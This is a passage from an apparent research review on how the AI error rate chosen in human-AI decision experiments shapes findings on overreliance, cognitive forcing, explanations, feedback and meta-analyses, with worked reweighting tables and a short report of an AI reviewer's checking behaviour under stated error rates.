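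In the ordinary conditions, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing conditions, they had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
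| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other two rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on questions the AI got wrong, though people still did much worse on them than those without AI. The paper is known for this result, but overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions the AI got right. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that drop separately, and it could be due to chance.

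The ten-item list also separates catching an error from fixing it. With forcing, people rejected the AI's wrong suggestion 52% of the time but found the right ingredient only 27% of the time. In every mistake, the AI overlooked the ingredient with by far the most carbohydrates and suggested removing one that had few. Anyone who looked at the plate for long enough had a fair chance of noticing this, so a pause should help people catch this kind of error.

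Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and later researchers have looked for lighter versions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tests partial explanations on shortest-path and text-correction tasks and reports that they reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. Srinivasan and Thomason added a ten-second pause only when participants had just reported high trust in the AI. The pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy at those moments.

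Srinivasan and Thomason found that timing mattered for explanations too. Supporting arguments written by GPT-4o helped when people saw them only when their trust was low. Showing them on every question helped less, and it made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always saw explanations saw too many misleading ones and stopped believing them. If that is right, the result depends on the error rate. Their better-calibrated AI was wrong on 29% of problems, so a participant who saw every explanation would have read about nine arguments for wrong answers in a session of 30, compared with one or two at an error rate of 5%.

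### Guidance that is right half the time

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, used a much higher error rate. They asked 295 people to tell which of 80 faces were real and which were generated by AI, with half of each kind. Each face appeared with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and exactly half were right. They did not tell participants this, and pay did not depend on performance.

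People who thought the guidance came from an AI judged 76% of faces correctly when the guidance was right and 55% when it was wrong. For guidance labelled as human, the figures were 76% and 58%. The label did not significantly affect overall accuracy or how often people agreed with the guidance.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it on about 30 of the 40 faces where it was right and only 17 of the 40 where it was wrong. But people who ignored the guidance would show a gap too, because they can tell some of the faces apart. Someone who judges 70% of faces correctly and never looks at the guidance would agree with it on 28 faces where it was right and 12 where it was wrong, a larger gap. In the study, the gap was also larger among participants who said they had not used the guidance, who agreed with it on 29.6 faces where it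 was right and 14.0 where it was wrong, than among those who said they had always used it, who agreed on 29.6 and 20.1.

The results look much more like people deferring to the AI indiscriminately. They are what one would expect if people blindly followed the AI on about a fifth of the faces and judged the rest themselves with 70% accuracy.

This design is bound to make such deference look like a fault, because guidance that is right half the time on a question with two answers carries no information. Someone who is 70% accurate alone loses 20 points of expected accuracy on every face where they defer, so any trait that makes people more willing to listen to an AI will appear to make them worse at the task. Pearson and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart when given AI guidance, and suggest that such guidance may be "uniquely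 placed to engender biases". If the guidance had been right 95% of the time, the same willingness to defer would probably have made those people more accurate. Participants who said they always used the guidance scored 62%, and those who said they never did scored 70%. If both groups had behaved the same way with an error rate of 5%, they would have scored 73% and 74%.

It is also hard to call the participants unreasonable, because the instructions said the guidance might be useful and they got no feedback during the main task that could have shown them otherwise.

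The design is well suited to measuring how far a prediction can move people's judgment. Because the guidance was unrelated to the truth, the researchers could show each face with right guidance to half the participants and with wrong guidance to the other half. The 21-point difference between the two is therefore due to the guidance and not to harder items. The design also produced 11,800 decisions made after wrong guidance, ten times as many as an error rate of 5% would have.

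The experiment can't establish whether people rely too much on a real detector. That depends on the detector's accuracy and on whether its mistakes follow a pattern that people could learn to recognise. The mistakes in the experiment had no such pattern, because the researchers assigned them without regard to the face.

Even the apparent overall cost of the guidance is uncertain. Pearson and colleagues compared their participants' 66% accuracy with a baseline of 67% from an earlier study and found no significant difference. But they had selected faces that people in the earlier study judged fairly well, and average accuracy on the selected faces was between 71% and 73%. Against that baseline, the guidance cost five to seven points. (Items chosen for high scores in one group usually score somewhat lower in the next, so the truth may lie in between.)

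### The same effects at other error rates

The table below reweights the effects from the studies that give enough figures. It also includes an experiment on advice without explanations from *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025). In the experiment, 108 people each answered 20 questions about managing diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong in 22.5% of the decisions. With its advice, accuracy rose from 71% to 80% where the AI was right and fell from 42% to 26% where it was wrong. People were no more likely to correct a wrong answer after right advice (42% of the time) than to give up a right answer after wrong advice (46%).

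All effects are in percentage points of accuracy, and a positive number favours the first option named.

| Study | Comparison | AI right | AI wrong | At 50% errors | At 20% | At 5% | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Forcing vs ordinary explanations | −5.0 | +19.0 | +7.0 | −0.2 | −3.8 | 21% |
| Chen and colleagues | Written reasoning vs verdict only | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.6 | +1.4 | +2.9 | 34% |
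| Chen and colleagues | Highlighting vs verdict only | +2.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.8 | 56% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Advice with ordinary explanations vs no AI | +32.3 | −41.0 | −4.3 | +17.7 | +28.7 | 44% |
| Chen, Luo and Sra | Advice vs no AI | +8.2 | −15.4 | −3.6 | +3.5 | +7.1 | 35% |
| Pearson and colleagues | AI guidance vs none, if people alone score 67% | +9.3 | −11.8 | −1.3 | +5.1 | +8.2 | 44% |
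| Pearson and colleagues | AI guidance vs none, if people alone score 72% | +4.3 | −16.8 | −6.3 | +0.1 | +3.2 | 20% |

The effect changes sign in every row except highlighting, where the effects are small enough to be due to chance. As errors become rarer, cognitive forcing goes from helpful to harmful, while advice and written reasoning go from harmful to helpful.

Rounding in the published results alone would allow a break-even rate anywhere from about 16% to 25%, so forcing could slightly raise or slightly lower accuracy at an error rate of 20%. If a correct answer also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, the break-even rate would be about 44%, and forcing would lower accuracy at most realistic error rates. Even at an error rate of 5%, forcing would still be worth the lost accuracy if a wrong answer where the AI was mistaken did more than five times as much damage as a wrong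 answer elsewhere.

The calculation can't be done for Bansal and colleagues' explanations, because they show results for AI-right and AI-wrong items only in a chart. For the beer reviews, it is still partly clear how the effect would change with the error rate. Explanations lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point at an error rate of 16%, and they helped only where the AI was right. With more errors the loss would grow, and at some rate below 16% it would become a gain. This rests on a one-point difference that was not statistically significant. The calculation also can't be done for the mazes, because Vasconcelos and colleagues report the effects as coefficients of a statistical model, without a table of accuracy on each kind of maze. Srinivasan and Thomason's results for explanations and pauses are mostly in charts as well.

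Reweighting assumes that people would treat each piece of advice the same way if errors were rarer, and the maze experiments give a reason to doubt this. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted less wrong advice when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, which suggests that they weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. Checking improves an answer only when the AI is wrong. Participants had practised with an AI that was wrong 20% of the time and had seen which answers were mistakes. Had it been wrong only 5% of the time, a check would have been a quarter as likely to find a mistake, and people might have checked less. They could still have checked an explanation like the path that turned blue, since that takes almost no effort, but probably not one that needs careful reading.

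## What reviews of these experiments found and how they criticise the methods

The main reviews of human-AI teams do not analyse how results change with the AI's error rate, though they could, because the experiments they cover have many different error rates. They have found that results depend heavily on whether the person or the AI does better alone, which researchers partly determine when they choose the evaluation items.

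### When teams beat both members

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues use *synergy* for what other researchers call complementarity. They measured it as the gap, in standard deviations, between the team's performance and that of whichever partner did better alone.

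On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better partner, meaning whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, and fell 0.54 short when it was the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on every task. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

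The AI's accuracy was the same on both tasks, so it can't explain the difference. But a different error rate could have reversed either result, even if people had treated right and wrong advice as before. If the AI had been wrong on half the hotel reviews, the team would have beaten both the AI alone and people alone, as long as people correctly judged at least a quarter of the reviews it got wrong. If the AI had been wrong on 5% of the birds, the team would have beaten the AI only if people were right on more than 96% of the photographs the AI got right. We can't tell from the overall scores whether people met either condition.

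The choice of items can also change whether a study counts people or the AI as the more accurate partner. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the model was wrong on half of the selected reviews, so a meta-analyst would count people as the better partner, even though the model was far more accurate than people on typical reviews. When researchers match the AI's accuracy to people's, a small change in the items can reverse which partner is better. In Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, two fewer AI mistakes in the set of 50 would have made the AI the more accurate partner.

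Vaccaro and colleagues coded 11 features of each experiment that might explain the differences, such as the type of task and whether the AI explained its advice, but they did not code the AI's error rate. Knowing whether the people or the AI performed better is a poor substitute. An AI that is 95% accurate, working with people who are 97% accurate, falls into the same group as an AI that is 55% accurate, working with people who are 60% accurate, though the second AI makes nine times as many mistakes. For tasks scored by accuracy, readers could calculate the error rate from the AI's score in the meta-analysis data, but reweighting the results would also require q1 and q0.

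The meta-analysis also doesn't account for the number of different AI mistakes in each experiment. It gives more weight to results that vary less across participants, regardless of how many items they judged. The number of images ranged from 15 to 500. In an experiment with 15 images and an error rate of 20%, all the evidence about AI mistakes comes from three images.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract their results for *AutoAnalysis*, a newer meta-analysis that covers generative AI and that they plan to keep updating. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. For the other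 91% of results, the analysis has no AI score from which to calculate an error rate, and it does not examine the error rate in the 171.

The two meta-analyses differ on explanations. The earlier one found that explanations made no significant difference, while the newer one found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included an explanation. The newer one measured improvement against people working alone, so the larger gain could come simply from people agreeing more often with an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

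### Measures that change with the error rate

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers and found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten papers checked whether people's final answers followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also considers the person's first answer. The other two measured how much the AI's influence helped or harmed decisions. The review records the type of task, the participants and whether the AI was real or simulated, but not how often its advice was wrong.

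Many of the measures depend on that information. Suppose people answer two-option questions with 70% accuracy before seeing the AI's advice, whether or not the AI is right. When they disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer 40% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. When they agree with it, they keep their answer. The table shows what a researcher would report at two AI error rates, using the review's formulas for overreliance and underreliance.

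| Measure | Papers using some version of it | 50% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 | 69% | 81% |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 | 63% | 80% |
| Switching to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 8 | 26% | 38% |
| Correct final answers after disagreeing | 5 | 68% | 44% |
| Overreliance (harmful switches as a share of disagreements) | 13 | 14% | 2% |
| Underreliance (right advice rejected as a share of disagreements) | 8 | 18% | 53% |
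| Switching from a wrong answer to right advice | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Keeping a right answer despite wrong advice | 9 | 80% | 80% |

People behave the same way in both columns, but underreliance looks slightly more common than overreliance in the first column and far more common in the second. Only the last two measures, from Schemmer and colleagues, stay the same, because each uses either only trials with right advice or only trials with wrong advice. Many researchers also avoid the problem for overreliance by calculating it only from trials in which the AI was wrong.

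Raees and Papangelis also count seven studies in which a design change improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance less appropriate and six with no clear effect. This tally is hard to interpret when the studies differ in both their measures and their error rates. For example, they list cognitive forcing as helpful, but if Buçinca and colleagues' results are reweighted for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy.

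### When a wrong answer is not a bad decision

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers should judge decisions by the information people had rather than by how things turned out. In their example, taking an umbrella on a day that stays dry is not necessarily a mistake, because it was sensible if the forecast made rain likely. Before calling participants biased, researchers need to check that a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from what the experiment provided. Working it out usually requires knowing how likely each outcome is, how the AI's advice relates to the outcome, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

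Telling people the AI's accuracy may not be enough for them to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which participants decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and that they lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or pass up a punctual one, but they don't know how common delays are. If the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, its warnings are right 80% of the time when half of all flights are delayed, but only 31% of the time when one in ten is. In the second case, the best response to a warning is to book the flight anyway.

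An undisclosed error rate causes a similar problem. Suppose someone is 70% sure of their answer to a two-option question, and an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs gives the other answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time overall, it has an 89% chance of being right here and the person should switch, but if it is right only half the time, that chance falls to 30% and they should keep their answer. Someone who switches and turns out to be wrong may therefore have made the best decision for the accuracy they assumed. This applies to Pearson and colleagues' participants, who did not know that half of their guidance was wrong.

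An earlier version of the paper, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Its standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition. Three did so in some conditions, 25 did not in any, and four did not describe their instructions clearly enough to tell. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one they used to pay them.

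Hullman and colleagues found studies that told participants how accurate the model was on its test data, then showed them a set of items on which its accuracy was different. If these participants also get feedback, they see the model make more or fewer mistakes than the instructions led them to expect. A researcher then can't easily say whether they should have believed the instructions or their own experience.

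The criticism is weaker when people can check an answer themselves, as with the highlighted maze paths, but the error rate still affects whether checking is worth the effort.

Experiments that don't meet the standard can still establish cause and effect, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers randomly assign some people to pause before they see advice, and those people accept wrong advice less often than the others, the pause caused the difference. But the experiment can't show that the people who weren't assigned to pause were irrational without a benchmark, such as the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework.

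Feedback gives participants another way to learn how often the AI is wrong, but few studies provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback about the right answer. Only ten papers included a condition with feedback. When the AI explained its advice, teams that received feedback scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the human or the AI working alone, while teams without feedback scored 0.31 below.

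This suggests that people may need to see outcomes before explanations become useful. But only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and their average could plausibly be zero. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could also explain the gap. The benefit may also depend on the error rate. In 30 trials, feedback would reveal 15 mistakes at an error rate of 50% but only one or two at 5%. At 5%, participants would soon learn that the AI is usually right but would have little chance to learn what its mistakes look like.

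### Whether long experiments cause overreliance

Participants may also accept wrong advice because they are tired or bored. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, points out that experiments commonly ask people to make 20 to 50 decisions in a row, which is unlike many real uses of AI. The researchers asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. The AI was wrong once in every block of five, so the researchers could track how people's response to its mistakes changed over time. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks.

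Among participants who did everything in one session, acceptance of wrong advice rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. They also spent less time on each biography. Participants who took breaks between shorter sessions accepted more wrong advice than the single-session group in the analysis by block, but a comparison of participants' averages found no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the task less tiresome.

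Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether people became tired or came to trust the AI more as they went along. Either way, an experiment that puts the AI's mistakes near the end would probably find more overreliance than one that puts them near the beginning.

The result also makes it harder to use a realistic error rate. Zhang and colleagues' participants each saw ten mistakes in 50 biographies. At an error rate of 5%, they would need to read 200 biographies to see ten mistakes. If people accept wrong advice more often as the series gets longer, the extra length alone could increase the overreliance measured.

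### Realism and experimental control

In the blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman argues against the defence that participants needn't be told the error rate because real users rarely know it either. People in an experiment have different goals and beliefs from people making the same decision in real life. If the instructions leave something out, each participant has to guess, and there is no reason to expect these guesses to produce realistic behaviour. A radiologist who has used a system for a year has some idea of how often it is wrong, even without being given a figure, while a participant who sees 30 items without feedback has much less information to judge from.

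The defence is more convincing for tools such as chatbots, whose users often never find out whether an answer was right. But it also requires a realistic error rate, because an experiment can only show how uninformed users fare if its AI is wrong about as often as the real system. If the AI is wrong half the time and participants aren't told, they know as little as real users do, but their usual assumption that the advice is probably right will mislead them much more often.

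Researchers can also reply that an experiment designed to explain behaviour doesn't have to resemble everyday use. Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, for example, are a reasonable way to find out whether people accept wrong advice less often when it is easier to check. This reply holds for claims about how people respond to wrong advice, but not for the claim that an explanation raises or lowers overall accuracy, which also depends on the model's error rate.

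Raees, Khan and colleagues argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026) that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decision-making. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis sampled, 20 tested people without relevant expertise, mostly online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Hullman and colleagues, by contrast, would accept an artificial task as long as participants had everything they needed to solve it.

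Researchers can satisfy both demands for the error rate by keeping the model's usual rate and telling participants what it is, as the design of *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* allowed. With a highly accurate model, however, each participant would see very few mistakes. Researchers could add more mistakes and reweight the results, but whether this is safe depends on how much people change their behaviour when the error rate changes, which an experiment with a single rate cannot measure.

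## Experiments that vary the rate or the order of AI errors

Reweighting assumes that people treat right and wrong advice the same way however often the AI is wrong. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the rate or order of errors and reports, for each condition, how people did when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Few experiments do this, and some of the most useful come from human-factors research on automated equipment, where *reliability* means the share of cases a machine gets right.

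### Catch rates at different error rates

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. Its 193 participants each planned 120 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles, and it was 65% reliable for about half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. The researchers told the first group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the second that it was highly reliable but not perfect, without giving either group the figures. After every mission, participants learned whether the aid had been right.

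The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong recommendations. But each participant also saw one of two displays. With the more detailed display, which showed how the aid had calculated its scores, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. With the simpler display, reliability made no detectable difference. The 11-point drop is suggestive at best, because the test for a difference between the displays was not significant and each person using the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

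Signal detection theory predicts a drop of this kind, but a larger one. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, an ideal reviewer who caught 76% of errors at an error rate of 35% would catch only about half of them at 10%. Gegoff and colleagues' participants seem to have adjusted in the same direction, but not as far.

People also handled right recommendations better when the aid was more reliable, with a success rate of 93% compared with 88%. Success meant accepting the recommendation and correctly saying whether the aid's information was accurate. The difference came mainly from the simpler display. With the detailed display, people did well on right recommendations from either aid, so the extra detail helped most when the aid was less reliable. A researcher who tested the detailed display only with the 65% aid would therefore overestimate how much it helps with the 90% aid, even after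 reweighting the results.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no effect of the error rate but a large effect of keeping it constant. In a flight simulation, 24 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched four gauges for faults. Participants had to notice the faults the system missed. The system always caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes for some participants, and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

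People whose system alternated between high and low reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose system stayed at one level caught far fewer throughout. Whether that level was high or low made no significant difference. Over the whole experiment, the alternating system missed as many faults as the two constant systems did on average, so the arrangement of the misses explains the difference in detection. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people judge unchanging automation early and then stop monitoring it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which covers 40 participants and may include some of the same people, also found substantially worse detection under constant reliability.

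With 24 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the error rate itself. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) reports an image-labelling experiment in which people came close to ideal behaviour. The 132 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. Each person labelled 192 images with help from one of three AI classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. Darker shades of green showed greater AI confidence, and participants saw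 the right answer after each image.

All three classifiers improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than they were. The teams also came close to a calculated upper limit, which counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. To reach that limit, people must accept every right answer from the AI and override every wrong one that they could have corrected themselves. Coming close with all three classifiers suggests that people used advice in much the same way at three different error rates. The evidence is indirect because the charts of the results do not separate images the AI got right from those it got wrong.

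The task was also unusually favourable, because people are very good at recognising dogs and boats, could see when the classifier was unsure, and had plenty of feedback. A weak assistant is less able to help on other tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that people may perform worse with automation than without it once its reliability falls below 70–75%, which would be a break-even error rate of 25–30%. But the image experiment suggests that this threshold depends heavily on how well people can judge the answers themselves.

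### Whether people want to use the tool at all

In most of these experiments, people see the AI's advice whether or not they want it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors, and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams with their own prompts. Participants earned 50 cents for each successful diagram.

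The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would value a turn at 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, compared with 20 cents under this calculation. Participants had some reason to depart from it, since the new diagrams varied in difficulty and success depended partly on their own prompts.

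The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. The mean bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

These bids measure willingness to use the tool. Participants never had to decide whether a particular diagram was right, so the results can't be used to estimate q1 or q0. They do suggest that if people outside the laboratory can choose whether to use an AI, some will give up on one that makes many mistakes. Those who continue may be more trusting than average, so the catch rate among users could fall as errors become more common, even if no individual becomes less careful.

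### Errors at the beginning and the end

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on the order of errors, reported in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to imitate mistakes that language models make. Each person checked ten figures. The first three were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. The other seven, four wrong and three correct, were the same for everyone.

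The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. People who began with three errors were no more likely to catch later ones, and at most slightly more likely to reject correct figures. This is also evidence about the effect of the error rate, because errors made up 70% of the full set for that group and 40% for the other. However, participants apparently got no feedback between tables, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to think the AI was unreliable.

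Because behaviour stayed so stable, it seems reasonable to reweight another result from the same experiment. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues warn that the extra work makes people less likely to correct the AI. Yet overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, although a fuller statistical model found no difference. The AI's error rate was 57% (four of seven). With fewer errors, the requirement would improve accuracy more, because it made people more accurate on the right figures and less accurate on the wrong ones.

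Late errors seem to matter more than early ones, at least for what people say about an AI. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images labelled by a simulated classifier. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was severe or mild, and participants played either military operators or social media moderators.

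Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Some participants who saw the mistake first said that the correct answers afterwards had persuaded them to trust the AI. The differences between individual groups were significant only in the military version, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, so the experiment cannot show whether a severe mistake would have made them check the next image more carefully. It does give researchers a reason to be careful with questionnaires at the end of a study, because if the order of the errors is fixed, the average trust rating may depend on whether the last few answers were right.

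Researchers can also easily overestimate how much people react to a mistake they have just seen. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which an AI contradicted something a participant was nearly certain of and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next task, participants changed their estimate after seeing the AI's recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But the gap shrank to less than one percentage point after controlling for each person's usual behaviour, the stage of the experiment, and how the recommendation compared with the person's first estimate. Stubborn participants were probably more likely to have these cases in the first place. The same problem could affect Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, if some doctors were more trusting throughout.

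### Errors of different kinds

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the kind of error mattered far more than the order in which errors appeared. People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying a definition from the instructions. These rates come from very few tables, so the exact figures may not generalise. Even so, the same people could appear careful or careless depending on which mistakes the researchers chose. Reweighting by the overall error rate would not correct for this.

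Errors can also be concentrated in one type of case. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, all 46 participants used both the screening tool skewed towards dengue fever and a version trained on balanced data. The researchers picked 60 cases for each version so that both were right exactly half the time and differed only in their pattern of errors.

When their first answer was wrong and the tool was right, people switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced version and 12% with the skewed one. When their first answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer 58% of the time with the balanced version and 75% with the skewed one. The skewed errors made people much less willing to follow the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Both versions were wrong half the time, so the error rate alone could not have predicted this difference.

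The sample was small, although each person judged 120 cases and the effect on following correct advice was large. A bigger problem is that the instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, while it was common among the cases in the experiment. Someone who believed the instructions had good reason to reject advice that kept diagnosing dengue. The 12% figure probably reflects this mismatch as much as it reflects how people respond to biased AI.

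Von Felten and colleagues also studied *base rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. As participants used the skewed version of the AI, they became more likely to choose dengue even before seeing its advice. The researchers interpret this as the AI's bias worsening participants' base rate neglect. But participants could also have concluded, correctly, that the experiment contained more dengue cases than they had been told to expect.

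### Feedback and stated error rates

People can adjust to an error rate only if they have some idea what it is. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) studied how people form that idea, using data from three earlier experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's true reliability usually changed without warning during the experiment, in one case dropping from 90% to 30%.

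On average, the estimates moved towards the true rate, but they lagged behind and never fully reached it. The most recent result also strongly influenced them. In the *delta rule*, one of the models Strickland and colleagues tested, people shift their estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between what they expected and what happened. Suppose the fraction is a tenth and someone thinks the aid is 90% reliable. One mistake lowers the estimate to 81%, and five right answers bring it back to 89%. Under this rule, people would be more suspicious of the aid at the second of two errors if it came right after the first than if many right answers came in between.

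In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, however, participants' trust did not follow changes in the automation's reliability, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. Their performance did follow these changes, but they may not have treated the advice differently, since a more reliable system raises performance anyway.

Telling people the error rate should have a quicker effect than letting them discover it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much a person should check if they know the rate and want to minimise the total time lost. In one example, a draft contains at most one mistake, which takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, while a missed mistake costs ten hours later on. The best policy is to keep checking until only about 0.85% of drafts would still contain a mistake. That means:

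catch rate = 1 − 0.85%/e

This reviewer catches about 92% of mistakes when 10% of drafts contain one and 58% when 2% do. When fewer than 0.85% contain one, checking is not worth the time, so the reviewer catches none. The share of drafts that go out with a mistake is the same at every error rate above 0.85%, so a more accurate AI saves time but doesn't improve the final work until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

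Lijo tested part of this with a Claude model that reviewed financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the source of each one. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked everything or nothing. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in every review.

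In another part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the error rate as 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it was given the true rate of 30%, and it caught only 3 of the 12 errors instead of all 12. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but checked nothing.

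Here the briefs and the errors were identical and only the stated error rate changed, yet the assumption of constant behaviour failed completely. This is evidence only about AI reviewers, and in fact about one model with its costs written into its instructions. Lijo says it isn't direct evidence about people, who don't usually do this calculation and might check a few figures out of habit.

### How far behaviour stays constant

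The assumption behind reweighting is most believable for short experiments that give participants neither feedback nor an error rate. Participants can then rely only on their prior expectations and the errors they notice, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that a few extra errors barely change those expectations. Researchers can reasonably reweight results from such experiments to predict similar ones, provided that the kinds of error stay the same.

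People probably become somewhat less watchful as errors become rarer if they get feedback or even a rough description of the AI's reliability. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. If Gegoff and colleagues had tested the detailed display only with the 65% aid and reweighted the results to an error rate of 10%, they would have overestimated the catch rate by 11 points, but their prediction of overall accuracy would have been off by only about one point because so few of the recommendations would be wrong.

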